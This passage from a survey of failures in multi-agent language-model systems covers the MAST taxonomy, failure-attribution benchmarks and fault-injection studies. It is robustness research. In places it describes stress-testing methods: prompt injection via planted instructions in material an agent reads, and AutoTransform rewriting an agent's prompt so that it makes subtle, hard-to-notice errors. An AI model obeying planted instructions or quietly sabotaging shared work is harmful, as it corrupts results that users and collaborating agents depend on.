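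MAST does not cover inefficiency. In one AppWorld run, the orchestrator and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to fetch the first ten songs of a playlist, one at a time, though a single request could have returned all ten. The team found that such detours could multiply costs tenfold or more, but chose to list only failures that affect correctness.

### A language model as annotator

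OpenAI's o1 labelled the full collection, using a prompt that contained the trace to be labelled, the definitions of the 14 modes and examples of each. To test o1, the team compared its labels with those of the human experts on the five traces of the third round. Its labels matched theirs in 94% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. Of the failures o1 reported, 83% were ones the experts had also marked (a precision of 0.83), and it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (a recall of 0.77).

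The 94% looks much better than the 0.77, and working through the calculation shows why. Out of every 100 labels, those figures imply roughly the following:

| | Experts say present | Experts say absent |
|---|---|---|
| o1 says present | 12 | 2 |
| o1 says absent | 4 | 82 |

The experts mark a failure as present in 16 cases out of 100, and o1 does so in 14. If each handed out its labels at random at those rates, both would say "present" in $0.16 \times 0.14 \approx 0.02$ of cases and "absent" in $0.84 \times 0.86 \approx 0.72$. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.745, and

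$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.94 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.77$$

Most of the 94% comes from agreeing that a failure is absent, which is easy because most failures are absent from most traces. An annotator that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

The examples in the prompt made a large difference. Without them, o1's recall fell to 0.62 and its kappa to 0.58.

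A kappa of 0.77 is respectable, but it comes from only five traces. With 14 modes each, they give 70 labels, of which the experts would have marked about 11 as present (or about 13, if the list still had 17 modes). A couple of different answers would noticeably change the recall, and the test is far too small to show how accurate o1 is on any single mode. If o1 regularly mistakes one mode for another, it will inflate one mode's share and shrink the other's, even if its overall accuracy is good. Some modes tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated annotator might confuse modes with similar symptoms.

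In a November tutorial, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) run the annotator on GPT-5 instead of o1. The newer model may well label more accurately, but the kappa of 0.77 was measured with o1, and labels from the two models are not automatically comparable.

### Where the 1,642 traces come from

The traces in the October 2025 collection are very unevenly spread over seven systems.

| System | Traces | Share of the collection |
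|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 597 | 36% |
| MetaGPT | 430 | 26% |
| ChatDev | 330 | 20% |
| Magentic-One | 195 | 12% |
| HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus | 30 each | 5% together |

MAST includes no traces from CAMEL, so it has no direct evidence on the role flipping and endless goodbyes that CAMEL's developers described. The other three libraries supply 83% of the traces, counting AG2 as a branch of AutoGen.

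This affects every overall percentage. If system $s$ contributes $n_s$ traces, with an average of $r_{s,m}$ labels for mode $m$ per trace and $r_s$ labels of any kind, the overall share of mode $m$ is

$$\text{share}_m = \frac{\sum_s n_s\, r_{s,m}}{\sum_s n_s\, r_s}$$

Systems with more traces have more influence on the total failure count. A failure that occurs once in every AG2 trace adds 597 labels to the total, while one that occurs once in every AppWorld trace adds only 30. Cemri and colleagues found that premature termination was a particular problem in AppWorld and step repetition in OpenManus, but those two systems together make up less than 4% of the collection. The total also depends on the mix of tasks, because AG2 mostly worked on mathematics, while MetaGPT and ChatDev mostly wrote programs.

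The shares in the two columns above are unstable. Between the earlier count and the April count, verification failures fell from 31% of all failures to 21%, failure to ask for clarification rose from 2% to almost 12%, and ignored input nearly vanished. The team had added traces and given most of the labelling to o1, and either change could have shifted the shares. A developer therefore can't assume that 17% of the failures in a new system will be repeated steps. The team cautions against comparing the systems' failure counts directly, because their tasks differed. It takes the fairly even spread over the three categories as a sign that the list has balanced coverage, but the spread could just as easily come from the choice of systems.

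A common failure is not always harmful. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), including some of MAST's creators, applied MAST to 310 attempts to find the causes of simulated computer outages. Agents running on Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, repeated steps in over 90% of their successful attempts. Repetition can be reasonable in this work, since an engineer who wants to know whether a service is recovering also checks the same reading several times. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59% of failed attempts and 71% of successful ones. Step repetition was the most common failure mode in the April count, but on tasks like these it does little to explain why a run failed.

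### How many of these failures need a second agent

The outage study also raises the question of whether the listed failure modes are specific to groups of agents. Its traces came from a single tool-calling agent, and most of the failure modes still applied. That agent could lose track of its history, drift off the task, stop too early, or describe one action and then take another.

Even within the coordination category, the most common failure mode in the April count, reasoning-action mismatch, does not require a group. It occurs when an agent fails to act on its own reasoning, and it accounts for 14 of the category's 37 percentage points. Information withholding and ignored input, the clearest cases of failure between agents, together made up about 11% of failures in the earlier count and under 2% in the April count.

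*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer, and keeps most of it. The main failures it drops are disobeying a role and other misalignment that occurs only between agents. It redefines withheld information and ignored input as failures to carry information from one step to the next.

MAST can still help in studying groups. A repeated step may look like one agent's mistake when the cause is a rigid turn-taking rule that makes the agent speak again. An agent may also act on a wrong assumption because another agent sounded certain. But the labels can't show how many of the failures would also have happened with a single agent. Finding that out requires running the same model alone on the same tasks and labelling those traces too.

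*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) provides some evidence on what the other agents contribute. It used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to search 1,828 traces for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome. It found at least one in 75% of failed runs and about 54% of successful ones. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20% of cases and worked around it in another 14%. An orchestrator stepped in for about 10%, and another ordinary agent repaired the error in only 1.4% (42 of 3,044).

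That rate of repair by other agents is very low for systems promoted on the idea that agents check each other. It probably understates what a good reviewer can do, since over a third of the traces came from one web-browsing system and most of the rest came from systems that were not built around review. The exact percentages also deserve some caution, because Huang and colleagues say that 1,048 of the traces come from the MAST collection and their table includes 223 from HyperAgent, but that collection has only 30 HyperAgent traces. Even a much higher rate of repair would still be low, though.

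### Better designs and better models

Cemri and colleagues blame many of these failures on how the systems are organised, so they doubt that better models alone will remove them. The October 2025 version of their paper includes two comparisons relevant to this claim.

The first comparison uses GPT-4o in two libraries. MetaGPT had fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but more verification failures, which fits MetaGPT's use of fixed documents and ChatDev's separate steps for review and testing. The second comparison uses two models in MetaGPT. GPT-4o had fewer design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same prompts, roles and documents, so "system design" failures depend on the model too.

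The team's main evidence comes from changing ChatDev while keeping GPT-4o and the users' requests the same. Clearer role prompts, including a firmer statement of who may end a conversation, raised the share of correct programs by 9.4 percentage points. A structural change that added a check of the program against the task's overall goals raised it by 15.6 points. The gains were marginal on tasks that the systems already handled well.

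Increases of 9.4 and 15.6 points are consistent with a set of 32 programs, where they would mean only three and five more correct programs. If the team ran each program once and the added check spoiled none of the earlier successes, five differences would all fall in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, and three would do so 25% of the time. The team describes the improvements as statistically significant, but for ChatDev alone that would require more runs than these figures imply. The April version also gives ChatDev's unmodified success rate as 33% in one place and 25% in another, a gap almost as large as the effect of the new role prompts.

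A later redesign had a bigger effect. In their November 2025 tutorial, Cemri and colleagues used MAST to debug a small system built with LangChain, another agent library. They replaced a redundant agent with one that had been missing and gave the agents a memory. Performance rose by 53% over the first version with the same model. The system was a teaching example with obvious faults, so the result is better evidence of how much the method can help a poor design than of how much it can help one already tuned. Sebin and colleagues contrast this gain with a limit of about 15.6% for fixes such as better prompts, but in the original study the structural change produced the 15.6-point gain, and better prompts produced a gain of 9.4 points.

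The experiments make a good case that design matters, because GPT-4o could produce more correct programs than it did in the original ChatDev. They can't show that design matters more than the model, because the model never changed. A newer model might make the added check unnecessary, and these experiments would not reveal that. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to run the original and revised ChatDev on both an old and a new model, then see whether the revision still helped and whether the same failures remained.

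Later studies did part of that experiment by changing the model within an existing library. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran MetaGPT with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a standard set of short programming problems. It solved 93.2% of them, up from 87.7% in its developers' original tests with an OpenAI model. The score for a single model working alone rose far more, from 67.0% to 90.2%, so the team's advantage shrank from about 21 points to 3. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for any team to help, and Gao and colleagues still found a consistent advantage for groups on very hard competition mathematics.

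They also found two ways a group could do worse than a single agent. In one, reviewers suggested so many unlikely edge cases that the coder lost track of the task. In the other, several agents were solving a mathematics problem in rounds, and one had proposed the correct answer, 55. A summarising agent reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the solver that had been right changed its answer to 28. Better models may make such mistakes less often, but a summary required by design to be that short would still omit the answer.

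*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of the model. It tested Magentic-One, one of the seven MAST systems, on 50 real software bugs. With the workflow unchanged, the system fixed 18% of them using Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort and 62% using Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The same switch raised success from 21% to 51% on a set of command-line tasks and from 73% to 98% on simulated customer service. The switch combines a stronger model with higher reasoning effort, and the tasks differ from ChatDev's, so the 44-point gain on the software bugs can't be compared directly with the 15.6 points from ChatDev's redesign. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the organisation of the agents was the main obstacle.

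A design change also helped in the same study. Sowietzki and colleagues let the weaker model do the work and trained a small controller to decide when to consult the stronger one, up to four times per task. This setup fixed 48% of the bugs at less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. Much of the benefit came from the stronger model's advice, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

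The outage study gives the most detail on which failures remain in newer models. Agents on Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the true causes on average, against 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their failed attempts averaged 2.6 failure modes each, compared with 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash never did. So at least one of the failures that MAST classes as a design problem disappeared with a better model and no redesign.

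Incorrect verification still occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts and 14% of its successful ones, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports similarly wide gaps for the other two models. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure and recommend preventing an agent from finishing until an outside signal, such as a cleared alert, confirms the result. Part of the correlation follows from the definition, since an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and submits it anyway must have checked it badly. But the advice is sensible, because an outside signal, like the output of AutoGen's code runner, gives the agent information it can't get by rereading its own work.

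## Finding the cause of a failure, and whether one list fits every system

A MAST label describes what annotators can see in a trace, which may not be enough to identify the cause. In a case like the failed phone login, the same mistake could come from withheld information, ignored input or lost conversation history. A developer who picks the wrong cause will repair the wrong part, for example by rewriting the phone agent's prompt when the memory settings are at fault.

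To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the text each agent received as well as the text it wrote, because the outputs alone can look identical. If the correct username format is in the supervisor's input when it acts, the supervisor ignored it. If the format is in an earlier message but no longer in the input, the system lost it.

Sowietzki and colleagues made this kind of check in their study of a weaker agent that can consult a stronger one. They labelled the failures with MAST, and human annotators then reviewed a sample. In the cases marked as ignored input, the weaker agent had received relevant advice but had not acted on it.

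One cause can also fit several labels. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for groups of agents, matches known causes to MAST's failure modes. A hostile instruction hidden in material that an agent reads fits five of them, including withheld information, ignored input and task derailment. The developers matched them by judgement, not measurement, but the result is plausible because an agent that follows a planted instruction may stop doing several parts of its job at once. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because several causes can also interact in one failure.

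### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed using language models for this and built a benchmark, Who&When, to test them. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. One of the systems is Magentic-One. An algorithm in the AG2 library generated the others, each for a particular question. The questions resemble requests to a human assistant and often require searching the web or reading files.

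The benchmark asks for the "decisive error". Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later ones to fit, and call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark counts the earliest as the cause.

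Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Under the definition, later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, fixing almost any mistake will save the run, so applying the definition literally would mean choosing the first mistake. The experts instead had to judge which mistakes were severe enough to cause the failure, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements can be subjective.

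They tried three ways of using a model to find the error that caused a failure. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. On Magentic-One, whose logs are long, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning models of the time, were also too inaccurate for practical use.

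### Fuller logs and different definitions

Some of this poor performance came from the logs, because Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from these logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the prompts, inputs, tool calls and system design for 220 failed runs. The runs come from AG2's team-building algorithm, Magentic-One and SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs.

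With the full record, a model that could search the log named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the same method scored about 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs cut step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the difference. The improvement of up to 76% reported in the abstract is relative, from about 17% to 30%. Letting the model also rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In all these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the original question. Without it, step accuracy with the full record fell to 26.1%.

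The studies also differ in what they count as a cause. Suppose the programmer in the tic-tac-toe pair forgets about draws, and the reviewer, whose job includes checking the rules, approves the game. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Zhang and colleagues count the earliest such step as the cause, so they would name the programmer. Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable as long as another agent still has the job of catching it, so they would name the reviewer. An investigator that names the programmer could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

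Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the first unrecoverable failure. In one Magentic-One run, Who&When's annotators had blamed a step from which the orchestrator recovered by switching from the web agent to the file agent. The run failed only later, when an agent invented a file path. Barke and colleagues define the critical step ambiguously, calling it both "unrecoverable" and the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover". The tic-tac-toe pair could have recovered from the missing rule but did not, so the two descriptions would identify different steps.

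The AgentRx benchmark has 170 failed runs, and people labelled each with a critical step and one of nine causes. Three annotators using the same guidelines reached an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. AgentRx derives rules from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. It then checks each step against those rules and gives a judge model the list of violations. For example, if an agent reports that 11 shirt options are available, AgentRx recounts them from the shop's data. The table compares GPT-5 as a judge with and without this kind of help.

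| Failed runs | Number | Median steps | Step accuracy, judge alone | Step accuracy, best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service, single agent | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incident response | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The extra evidence adds between 2 and 13 percentage points, though choosing the best setting for each row slightly inflates the tool's results. Run length probably matters more. In a run of three steps, a random guess is right a third of the time. On Magentic-One, GPT-5 finds the step that caused the failure only about a third of the time, even with the extra evidence. That is still far above the 8.77% from 2025, although the labels follow a different definition.

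### When experts disagree about the cause

Other researchers doubt that a failed run has a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 logs of Magentic-One and automatically designed teams of agents. Three experienced AI practitioners read every log separately. They marked each step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what a good strategy looked like.

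Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of these differences reflect real disagreement about how to do the task. If an agent writes code before searching the web, an expert who would have searched first sees a mistake, while another sees a reasonable plan. But experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert would mark many steps that a lenient one wouldn't, even if they agreed on the worst error. The high agreement in the AgentRx study suggests that shared instructions can remove much of the disagreement. However, experts following the same instructions could still consistently choose the wrong cause.

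Therefore, In and colleagues score an investigator on how well it ranks the steps. A ranking gets the top score of 1 if it starts with the steps that most experts marked. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter logs from automatically designed teams, Claude scored 0.79 and random ranking scored 0.31. Combining the answers of different models raised the Magentic-One score to 0.50.

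In and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated the models because their benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, since a model that chooses a defensible second cause deserves some credit. But In and colleagues also used newer models and scored answers more leniently, and 0.44 still leaves much room for improvement. For a developer, a short ranked list of suspects is probably more useful than one confident answer.

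### Repairing an error and running the system again

A more direct way to find a cause is to correct the suspected step and see whether the run succeeds. In their MASIF study, Huang and colleagues did this for the hidden errors, which their judge model had marked as not decisive by themselves. They took 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations of system and task. For each error, they restored the system to its state just before the error, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a corrected step, and let the agents continue. They then compared the result with a replay that kept the original step.

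On multiple-choice exam questions, 1% of MetaGPT's failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and 47% succeeded when replayed with repairs. For ChatDev, the figures were 8% and 36%. Magentic-One gained only about five points, which could be chance. On a set of school mathematics problems, AG2 succeeded in 42% of unchanged replays of failed runs and 49% of repaired ones. Success after one correction therefore proves little by itself, because the run might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Who&When's definition does not account for this randomness.

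The large gains for MetaGPT and ChatDev suggest that many supposedly minor errors did decide the outcome, but they may also reflect help from a better model. The team had regenerated both systems' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and a correction written by Gemini could easily bring the agents closer to the right answer than fixing the error alone would. Separating these effects would require having Gemini also rewrite steps that contained no error.

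*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids human labels by using tasks in which every step has a known answer. Agents work through escape rooms made of puzzles, and a program checks each action. Between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so even a perfect record of which steps were wrong would not show which ones mattered. The errors also differed between models in ways that overall ability doesn't explain. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong next puzzle about a third of the time but almost always read the clues correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong next puzzle but misread more than half of the clues.

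### One list or a new list for each system

If failures vary this much with the model and the task, a fixed list such as MAST may not suit a new system. The best evidence that it can is that annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.79 when they applied it to two systems that weren't used to build it. But two annotators also agree when neither marks a failure that the list has no label for, so agreement can't show whether the list is complete.

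Barke and colleagues' list of nine causes offers a partial check on whether MAST is complete. Four of the nine have no label in MAST: an invalid tool call, a request for which no tool exists, a block by a safety policy or access restriction, and a technical fault such as an unreachable service. Their tool assigned one of these four causes to 7.6% of 1,022 MAST traces, but there were no human labels to check it against. The share was larger in their human annotations of Magentic-One, where about 13 of the 44 failures had one of these causes, and nine of those were blocks. MAST's labels can describe what the agents did before or after a block, but not the block itself.

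*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with MAST, introduces AdaMAST, a method that builds a new list for each system. A language model reads a system's traces, works out what roles the agents play, and proposes failure modes for the system as a whole, for particular roles, and for the subject matter. It then merges duplicates and drops proposals that the traces do not support. Four models apply the draft to new traces, five at a time, and the list is accepted once their average kappa on broad areas of failure reaches 0.75. The resulting lists include failures that no general list would include, such as a physics answer that violates a physical law.

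The team compared lists for six domains with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one list contains "repeats steps", "stops too early" and "wrong algorithm", and another contains "repeats steps", "stops too early" and "wrong units". They share two of four different items, so the index is 0.5. The average index over all pairs of the six real domains was 0.14, which is about what two lists of 20 items would have if they shared five.

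Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed checklist is not enough, but the index is sensitive to wording. If the second list in the example says "unfinished reasoning" instead of "stops too early", the lists share one of five items and the index drops to 0.2, even though the failures haven't changed. When the team translated each list into a fixed set of general failures, such as looping or running out of memory for the conversation, the average overlap rose to 0.50. But this also left out failures with no general equivalent, so it can't show how much of the original difference came from wording alone.

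The low figure is also partly a result of the method, which reserves a group for failures specific to the subject. The final list for a set of university-level mathematics problems has four system failures and nine subject failures, and the list for a reading test with arithmetic has four and ten. Even if all four system failures matched, the lists would share four of 23 distinct items, an index of 0.17. An average of 0.14 is therefore compatible with a common core of general failures, which is roughly what MAST is meant to describe.

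A more practical test of the new lists is whether they help agents do better. In one experiment, SWE-agent paused at set points to check its recent work for the failures on a list. Running on GPT-5, it fixed 50% of 50 software bugs without such checks, 60% with free-form reflection, 68% with the fixed MAST list and 70% with its own adapted list. The last two results, 34 and 35 bugs from a single run each, are not really different. Claude Code, another programming agent, averaged 64.0% over three runs without a list, 67.3% with MAST and 70.7% with the adapted list.

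The adapted lists had a clearer advantage when the team used them to redesign a system automatically. On 655 competition mathematics problems, the redesigned system scored 87.9% with free-form feedback, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with AdaMAST, again from single runs. The adapted list did better than MAST in every comparison, usually by a few points. A developer with a new system could reasonably start with MAST and add the missing failures after reading some traces.

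### Which failures need a second agent

The outage study showed that most of MAST's failure modes can also occur in a single agent. The mapping in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives the details.

| MAST failure mode | Treatment in the mapping | Equivalent in a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | Kept | The same failure |
| Premature termination | Kept | The same failure |
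| Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification | Kept | The same failure |
| Step repetition | Reinterpreted | Replanning in circles, or repeating an action that has no effect |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Reinterpreted | Stopping at the wrong point |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Reinterpreted | Clicking the wrong control or calling a tool incorrectly |
| Loss of conversation history | Reinterpreted | Losing information from an earlier step |
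| Conversation reset, withheld information, ignored input | Reinterpreted | Losing information from an earlier step |
| Disobeying the role specification | Removed | None |
| Other misalignment between agents | Removed | None |

The mapping doesn't list task derailment or failure to ask for clarification, which presumably belong to the last row. Neither needs a second agent, since a single agent can drift off its task or guess when it should have asked the user. That leaves three modes that, in their original sense, need a second agent: stepping outside an assigned role, withholding information from another agent, and ignoring what another agent said.

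The same study applied its adapted list to 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them the agent had completed the task, in seven the task was broken, and five were unclear. Anyone who trusts the automatic score may therefore look for the cause of a failure that never happened. The most common type among the 122 real failures was repeating an action that had no effect (36 cases). One agent clicked "All results" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Only two failures involved information lost between steps, the category that combines four of MAST's modes. The counts are approximate because the two model judges agreed only moderately on the type of failure (kappa 0.41).

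Communication failures can be rare even in systems with more than one agent. Ignored input accounts for only 1.9% of failures in the MAST collection, compared with 17.3% across Sowietzki and colleagues' experiments with an adviser. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* defines this failure as disregarding feedback, so its frequency depends on how much feedback a system produces and when.

Sowietzki and colleagues kept the same two models throughout and varied how the timing of advice was chosen. On software bugs, ignored input was the main failure in none of the unsuccessful runs when the orchestrator decided when to ask for advice, which it seldom did. It was the main failure in 16% of unsuccessful runs when advice came at random moments and 58% when a trained controller chose the moments, although the amount of advice was similar. The controller's runs failed less often overall, which inflates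 its percentage, but the number of such failures also rose, from roughly 17 out of 150 runs with random timing to 45 out of 150 with the controller. More than half of the controller's advice came just before the weaker agent delivered its work, when that agent was most likely to ignore it.

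## What one faulty agent does to the rest of the group

In fault injection, researchers corrupt a chosen agent or message in a defined way, let the group carry on, and compare the result with a clean run of the same task. Engineers have long tested hardware and networks this way because many faults are too rare to wait for. Failure attribution, by contrast, starts with a failed run and looks for the cause.

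With the tic-tac-toe pair, a researcher could delete the rule about draws from the programmer's code just before the reviewer receives it. If the pair usually delivers a correct game but usually fails after the deletion, the deletion causes the failures. Reading traces can't establish this, because a natural mistake often comes with other problems, such as a vague request, that might have spoiled the game anyway. The researcher can also repeat the test with a second reviewer to see whether that helps.

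Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, measure the damage from a fault $f$ with a robustness score:

$$RS_f = \frac{N_{f,\text{success}}}{T_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{base}}$ is the number of tasks the group solves without faults, and $N_{f,\text{success}}$ is how many of those it still solves with the fault. If the pair writes 80 correct games in clean runs and still gets 60 of those right after the deletion, the score is 0.75. Clean runs also differ from one another, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every clean and corrupted condition three times in *When Messages Go Wrong*. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, so some of the damage they report is probably ordinary variation between runs.

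Fault injection also can't show how often a fault occurs naturally, since the researchers decide when it happens. But it is getting easier. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can corrupt messages, model calls or tool calls and record paired traces of the clean and corrupted runs, though users still have to compare the traces themselves.

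### Whether the group has another source

Earlier studies had given agents in CAMEL and MetaGPT hostile roles but did not measure the damage to ordinary work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured that damage by introducing errors in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role prompt so that the agent keeps its job but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts the messages it sends. By default, it alters a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message from that agent. AutoInject gives more control over the errors, because an agent told to make subtle mistakes sometimes makes none.

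The team tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each run had one faulty agent.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: work passes one way | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | 23.7% |
| Flat: agents talk back and forth | CAMEL, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical: one agent sits above others that talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

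The order was the same for both models and both methods. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, which can't average 5.5% and are probably left over from an earlier version.) Huang, Zhou and colleagues recommend hierarchies because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question. But their advantage may come more from the extra answers than from the hierarchy. When one of MAD's two debaters is faulty, the other still works on the question, whereas MetaGPT has only one coder.

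Zhou and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking in October 2026. They built three workflows in AutoGen and ran them on 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair, with three models, one of them DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, and the worker's evidence passes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat workflow adds a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor assigns the worker a task and receives the evidence. After a communication fault, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

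The two studies define "flat" and "hierarchical" differently, and the supervisor in the second study has only one worker. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that a group survives a fault if the correct information can still reach the deciding agent by a route the fault didn't affect. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, the flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's. When they interfered before the two routes split, the difference was less than 0.7 points.

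The gap between 53% and 3% therefore comes largely from the experiment's design. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the evidence on that last stretch, while the direct line carried a copy made before the corruption. If most of the faults had come earlier, the three workflows would have scored about the same. The experiment shows clearly why a second route helps, but it gives little reason to prefer flat workflows in general.

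A chance to fetch the information again can serve the same purpose as a second route. In 110 of the web administration runs, the researchers dropped a message that returned data to the agents. The agents later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. Even a much better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive, and switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs in a mixed set of faults, compared with 19.3% to 27.0% for switching to the flat workflow.

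The faulty agent's position may matter too. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues corrupted CAMEL's user agent, which gives the instructions, the pair solved 25.3% of the programming problems, compared with 29.3% when they corrupted the assistant. MetaGPT solved 22.0% with a corrupted product manager and 26.8% with a corrupted engineer. These gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164, so they are weak evidence that errors by higher-level agents do more harm.

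### How much do errors grow?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated an error amplification factor for each structure. The team, from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, giving single agents and groups the same tools and computing budget. The factor was 17.2 for agents that work separately and have their answers combined, and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator.

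This does not mean that separate agents fail 17 times as many tasks. A single agent already failed 53% of them, so that would be impossible. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" estimate, based on the text in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The paper defines the effect on results separately, as the group's error rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{group}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

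For separate agents, this is $0.630 / 0.534 \approx 1.18$. The last column below applies the same formula to the average success rates for the other structures.

| Structure | Trace-level factor | Tasks solved | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, answers joined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate between equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
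| Orchestrator plus messages between equals | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what these averages give. By either estimate, the effect on results is far smaller than a factor of 17.2. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret for separate agents, since they do not coordinate and the same paper records no coordination failures for them. It also did not significantly predict performance once the team accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The data do support the more modest conclusion that joining unchecked answers together works worse than using one agent, and that adding an orchestrator removes most of that loss.

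An orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a false claim as an infection and measures how much of the group it reaches. In groups built around a central agent, the claim spread quickly and reached every agent. In decentralised groups, the fitted rate of spread was a little over half as high, but the claim still reached 98% of the group. The claim can spread without a self-replicating prompt because agents pass it along during their normal work. The two studies are compatible if a central agent catches some of its subordinates' errors but sends its own errors to all of them.

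### Which faults a group can repair

In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues introduce 15 types of fault in three ways. They rewrite prompts before the run (four types), rewrite an agent's output during the run (eight), or send messages to the wrong place or too many times (three). They tested MetaGPT on programming, CAMEL on simulated online shopping and Table-Critic on questions about tables. In Table-Critic, a judge agent checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for correction. They ran each system on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3.

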